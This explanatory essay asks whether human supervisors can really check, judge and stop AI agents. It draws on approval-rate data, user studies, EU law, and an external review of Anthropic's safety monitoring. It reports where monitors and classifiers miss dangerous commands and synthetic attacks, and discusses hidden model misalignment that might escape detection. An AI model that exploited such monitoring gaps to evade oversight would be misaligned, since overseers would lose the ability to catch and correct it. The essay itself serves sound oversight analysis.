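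Some people will stay because a regulator, a customer or an insurer insists on human approval. An approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the work. *Who Approved This?* studies a financial technology start-up where agents acted through employees' accounts in a system whose approvals served as evidence of compliance. Even when a real person approves the output, the firm may not want to pay for a proper check. If an error costs it $1,000, a $75 check prevents an average of $30 in losses, while clicking "approve" takes half a minute and costs $1.25.

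## Whether human supervisors can see, judge and stop what agents do

A recorded approval doesn't prove that the reviewer exercises real oversight. To find out, a firm has to look at the reviewer's working conditions and at what happens when an agent makes a mistake.

### Five tests of oversight

A supervisor with the information, time, competence and authority for real oversight should also change an outcome now and then. A firm can test each of these directly:

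1. Does the person get the relevant information? Ask them to work out, from their own screen, what the agent changed and what it assumed.
2. Do they have time to use it? Divide their working hours by the number of decisions they have to make.
3. Do they know enough to judge? Give them work with known mistakes in it and count how many they find.
4. Can they stop the work? Have them halt an agent in the middle of a task and see whether it stops before its next important step.
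5. Do they ever change the outcome? Look for cases that ended differently because of them.

Someone who supervises excellent agents could go months without needing to change anything, so an unbroken run of approvals doesn't by itself show whether they are checking the work. The simplest way to find out is to plant a few mistakes and see whether they catch them.

A person can review an agent's work without being able to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, where the work can go ahead even after a person rejects it, from a gate that controls what happens next. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a person also has no meaningful control if the request for approval arrives after the agent has made the payment or sent the message.

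Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers, technical documents and other sources about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's access to tools, and 37 clearly described the record of its actions. Only six made clear where a person or a rule could intervene, and only two explained how to recover from a bad action. Developers may have controls they don't describe, and the sample favoured detailed sources, so these figures aren't estimates of how many agents lack such controls. But a firm choosing an agent from its public documentation will learn much more about what the agent can do than about how to stop it.

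### What the law requires

European law includes most of these tests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

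Article 14 is probably not yet binding in December 2026. The act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A firm that uses a high-risk system should confirm the final dates before relying on the delay.

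Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts automated decisions that significantly affect a person if no human is involved. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a token gesture doesn't count as involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

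Two court cases show how this works in practice. In 2023 Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed decisions to close drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee signs the final letter.

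| Test | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR guidance and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The reviewer considers all the relevant data |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Competence | Overseers have the necessary competence and training | The reviewer is competent to change the decision |
| Authority | Overseers can override the output and stop the system | The reviewer has the authority to change the decision |
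| Effect on outcomes | No required rate of changed decisions | Heavy reliance on a score can make the score itself the decision |

The lack of a minimum time for supervision matters most for agents, because a firm could appoint a trained person with full authority and then send them a thousand approval requests a day. The laws also cover only some of agents' work. Both cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually neither covers one that writes software or plans an advertising campaign, so the firm can decide how closely to supervise it.

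Rules that require human oversight can also do harm. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp (2026)* recounts Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. In its account, low-level oversight mostly creates compliance on paper and moves the blame to whoever clicked "confirm". That person can be blamed even without the power to change the decision.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

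*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find an agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that lets a person follow an agent's steps as it browses the web, take over, or approve important actions.

In one study, participants had an agent work on three tasks at once: order a pizza, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.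 Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Participants complained that the record of the agent's steps was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in another study: a flowchart of the steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others.

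People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Judging by process works less well for an agent that follows a sensible plan and then misreads one number than for a colleague, since people who approach a task the right way usually get it right.

The last study compared the original record with a new display that combined the specification with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

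| | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people correctly spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people correctly spotted an error (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the original record. The new display helped people find errors faster, but not more of them. It also made them more confident when they were wrong than when they had caught a mistake.

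With 12 participants, the estimates are very uncertain, and the increase in confidence could be close to zero. The setting was also unlike most jobs. Participants knew that their task was to judge the answer, and they could use a browser to do the work themselves, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. Half of the answers were wrong, and people probably look harder when errors are that common. These conditions suggest that a busy supervisor would miss more errors, though an expert in the subject might miss fewer.

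### How often people approve, refuse and interrupt

Coding agents provide much larger samples. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests from the company's coding agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and almost half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules, most of them very broad, that approve some commands automatically.

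A high approval rate is what careful people would produce if they were supervising good agents. It is also what inattentive people would produce with bad ones. Suppose a share *q* of an agent's requests is bad, the person refuses a share *d* of the bad ones, and they refuse a share *f* of the good ones by mistake or preference. Then

approval rate = 1 − *qd* − (1 − *q*)*f*

Suppose a person refuses only bad requests. If 3% of requests are bad and the person catches all of them, the approval rate is 97%. If 20% are bad and the person catches only 15% of those, the approval rate is also 97%, but 17 bad actions get through in every hundred requests. Any comparison over time has the same problem, since the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that the agents improved or that people stopped reading.

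Anthropic measured *d*, which is necessary to separate the two explanations. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

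If real users caught dangerous commands at the same 13.6% rate and refused nothing else, their 3% refusal rate would mean 22% of all commands were dangerous. That is hard to believe, so most refusals probably have other causes, such as a user wanting the work done differently, and even refusals are therefore weak evidence about safety.

An automated classifier that checks each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' review would have raised the total only to 943, because they stopped just six commands that the classifier had let through.

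The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company's database is at risk. Anthropic was also using the study to justify a change to its product. But the testers would have had to be several times more careful at work to come close to the classifier, and the classifier also did better in Anthropic's data from real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

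Reviewers of finished code may lose attention in a similar way. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* summarizes an analysis of over 11,000 reviews of agents' work, in which approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on individual lines fell by 22% with longer use. The analysis did not plant errors to test whether reviewers caught them, so better agents could explain these changes equally well.

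Some of the data are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of agents changes with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a person's instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

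Letting an agent run and interrupting it when needed may be better supervision than approving every command. Someone who has learned where an agent tends to go wrong can ignore the routine steps and intervene when it matters. People who use agents a lot may also give them harder work, which needs more correction. Anthropic points out that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. An interruption shows that the person was watching and could stop the agent, but not whether they stopped it before it did any damage.

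### How much attention each action gets

Suppose one person supervises 12 agents, and each takes 80 actions an hour. Checking all 960 actions would leave the person 3.75 seconds for each, even if they did nothing else. Nobody can read a command, understand its purpose and decide whether it's safe in that time, at least not for a whole day.

The number of agents in this example is high but realistic, since Duthu ran as many as a dozen. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agents to one person, with each agent acting at the same rate, the supervisor would have 14.5 seconds per action.

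The rate of 80 an hour is harder to replace with a measured figure. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes about AI research, the median turn in Anthropic's study lasted 45 seconds. An agent that took such turns back to back would finish 80 an hour, so a supervisor of twelve agents would again have 3.75 seconds per finished turn. But most agents finish fewer than 80, because some turns last much longer than the median and agents often wait between turns for instructions. However, a single turn can contain many commands, so a supervisor may have more to check in each one.

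In the last user study, people took 221 seconds to check each answer with the better of the two displays. At that rate, a person could check 16 answers an hour, so they could keep up with 12 agents only if each delivered no more than one result every 44 minutes. With 3.1 agents, each could deliver one every 11 minutes. Even at this pace, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers.

Even these figures assume that supervisors spend the whole day checking. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Two hundred checks of 221 seconds each would take more than 12 hours, while 200 decisions of ten seconds each take about 33 minutes, which people can spare.

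### Reviewing only the steps that matter

A firm can instead ask for approval only before consequential or irreversible steps, such as deleting data, paying a supplier or sending a message to a customer.

| What the person reviews | Decisions an hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action by 12 agents | 960 | 3.75 seconds |
| Every action by 3.1 agents | 248 | 14.5 seconds |
| 5% of the actions by 12 agents | 48 | 75 seconds |
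| 1% of the actions by 12 agents | 9.6 | 6 minutes 15 seconds |

At 221 seconds per check, the person with 12 agents can review at most 1.7% of the agents' actions. With 3.1 agents, the limit is 6.6%. So one person can't check everything, but selective review makes real oversight possible if few steps need checking. It may also help people stay alert, since the testers did best early in a session. But even then they caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so besides getting fewer requests, the person needs to see why each one deserves attention.

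A person who reviews only the actions a classifier flags depends on that classifier, because they never see what it lets through. In the tester experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. In another evaluation, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. People are also bad at noticing what an automatic aid has missed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 1999 flight simulation in which people with an aid that sometimes failed to warn them missed 41% of problems, while people without one missed 3%.

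Letting a person overrule the filter can also make things worse. Suppose the filter flags 89% of dangerous commands and a person decides whether to allow each flagged command. If the person refuses 60% of them, the two together stop only 53% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% if the filter blocked everything it flagged. A firm could get most of the benefit of both by letting the person stop any command but requiring a second person's approval to overrule a block. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

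A filter for irreversible steps also does little to catch bad judgement. When Magentic-UI's agent guessed the price of a child's aquarium ticket, it didn't delete anything or spend any money, but its guess could have led the family to buy the wrong passes. A company's agent might similarly base a sales forecast on a wrong assumption, and no rule about dangerous commands would catch that.

Plans are a better place to look for that kind of mistake. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of those rejections must come from people changing their minds about what they want, so the 39% figure is poor evidence that people are good at finding errors. But changing direction before any work starts is a large part of a supervisor's job. The difference between the two rates suggests that people use their authority when a decision is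 about goals they understand and is still easy to change.

### How far a developer's monitoring can be relied on

If people see only what automatic monitoring passes on to them, their oversight can't be much better than the monitoring. Developers know far more about their monitoring than customers do, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a detailed case for its own. It describes systems that review internal use of the company's models after the fact, and others that can block an action before it happens. The report argues that catastrophic harm from known forms of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) would probably be caught or limited. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" for a hidden form that affected everything a model did.

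METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

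That last finding is the most relevant to human supervisors. A reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even though Anthropic published far more about its monitoring than most companies do. If safety depends mostly on what the models can't do, it will weaken as they improve, unless the monitoring improves at the same pace.

The review is limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic approved the review even though it wasn't favourable, so the veto probably didn't soften the main findings. The review is also about catastrophes, whereas ordinary supervisors are more likely to deal with problems such as an agent about to delete the wrong database. A monitor may be very good at noticing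 these even if it can't rule out hidden misalignment.

METR got much more access for two assessments it published in November, but the public didn't. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can read these conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind the first assessment. A supervisor at a customer's firm is in an even worse position, and shouldn't count a developer's assurances as their own check.

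### The person a firm keeps because they are cheap

Suppose a firm keeps a project coordinator at $1,200 a day because an agent with the same memory would cost more. The coordinator knows why the team dropped a feature last year and which customer is close to leaving. The coordinator passes decisions between 12 agents, each of which sends an hourly summary of its work. They can comment on the work, but only an engineering manager can stop it.

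The best argument that this is real oversight is that the coordinator can recognize mistakes nobody else can. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two of the twelve participants noticed the assumption. A person who knew where the family lived would have seen that it was wrong without knowing how the agent worked. The coordinator could likewise recognize that an agent is about to rebuild the dropped feature. If the engineering manager usually acts on the coordinator's warnings, the coordinator changes outcomes, whatever their job title. The coordinator also has enough time, because 12 checks of 221 seconds take 44 minutes of each hour, at least while each agent sends only one short summary.

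But the coordinator can use that knowledge only if the relevant fact reaches them. If a summary gives the total saving but leaves out the assumption about residency, even someone who knows the family's address will see nothing wrong. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system that took the step may also be the one that explains and vouches for it. The coordinator may also lack the technical background to check the work behind the summary. And if the agents keep learning on the job, the coordinator's sense of where they tend to go wrong will go out of date.

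The coordinator's lack of authority to pause the agents is the strongest reason to call this oversight nominal. When a dozen agents are running, a warning that a manager doesn't read for two hours may come too late. Giving the coordinator that authority wouldn't cost the firm much. At $14.40 an hour per agent, pausing all twelve for an hour by mistake would waste about $173 of computing, close to the coordinator's hourly pay of $150, plus whatever the delay costs. If the firm builds a project around the coordinator's memory but won't risk that amount on their judgement, it is using them as a store of information.

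As described, the coordinator helps steer the project but doesn't oversee the agents. To oversee them, the coordinator would need access to the agents' original records, a list of the assumptions behind each result, and a stop button they can use without a manager. They would also have to give up some other work, because the 16 minutes left in each hour aren't enough to check many summaries while relaying decisions among 12 agents. The firm could then plant a mistake that only someone with the coordinator's background would recognize, such as a plan to bring back the dropped feature, and see whether the work stops.
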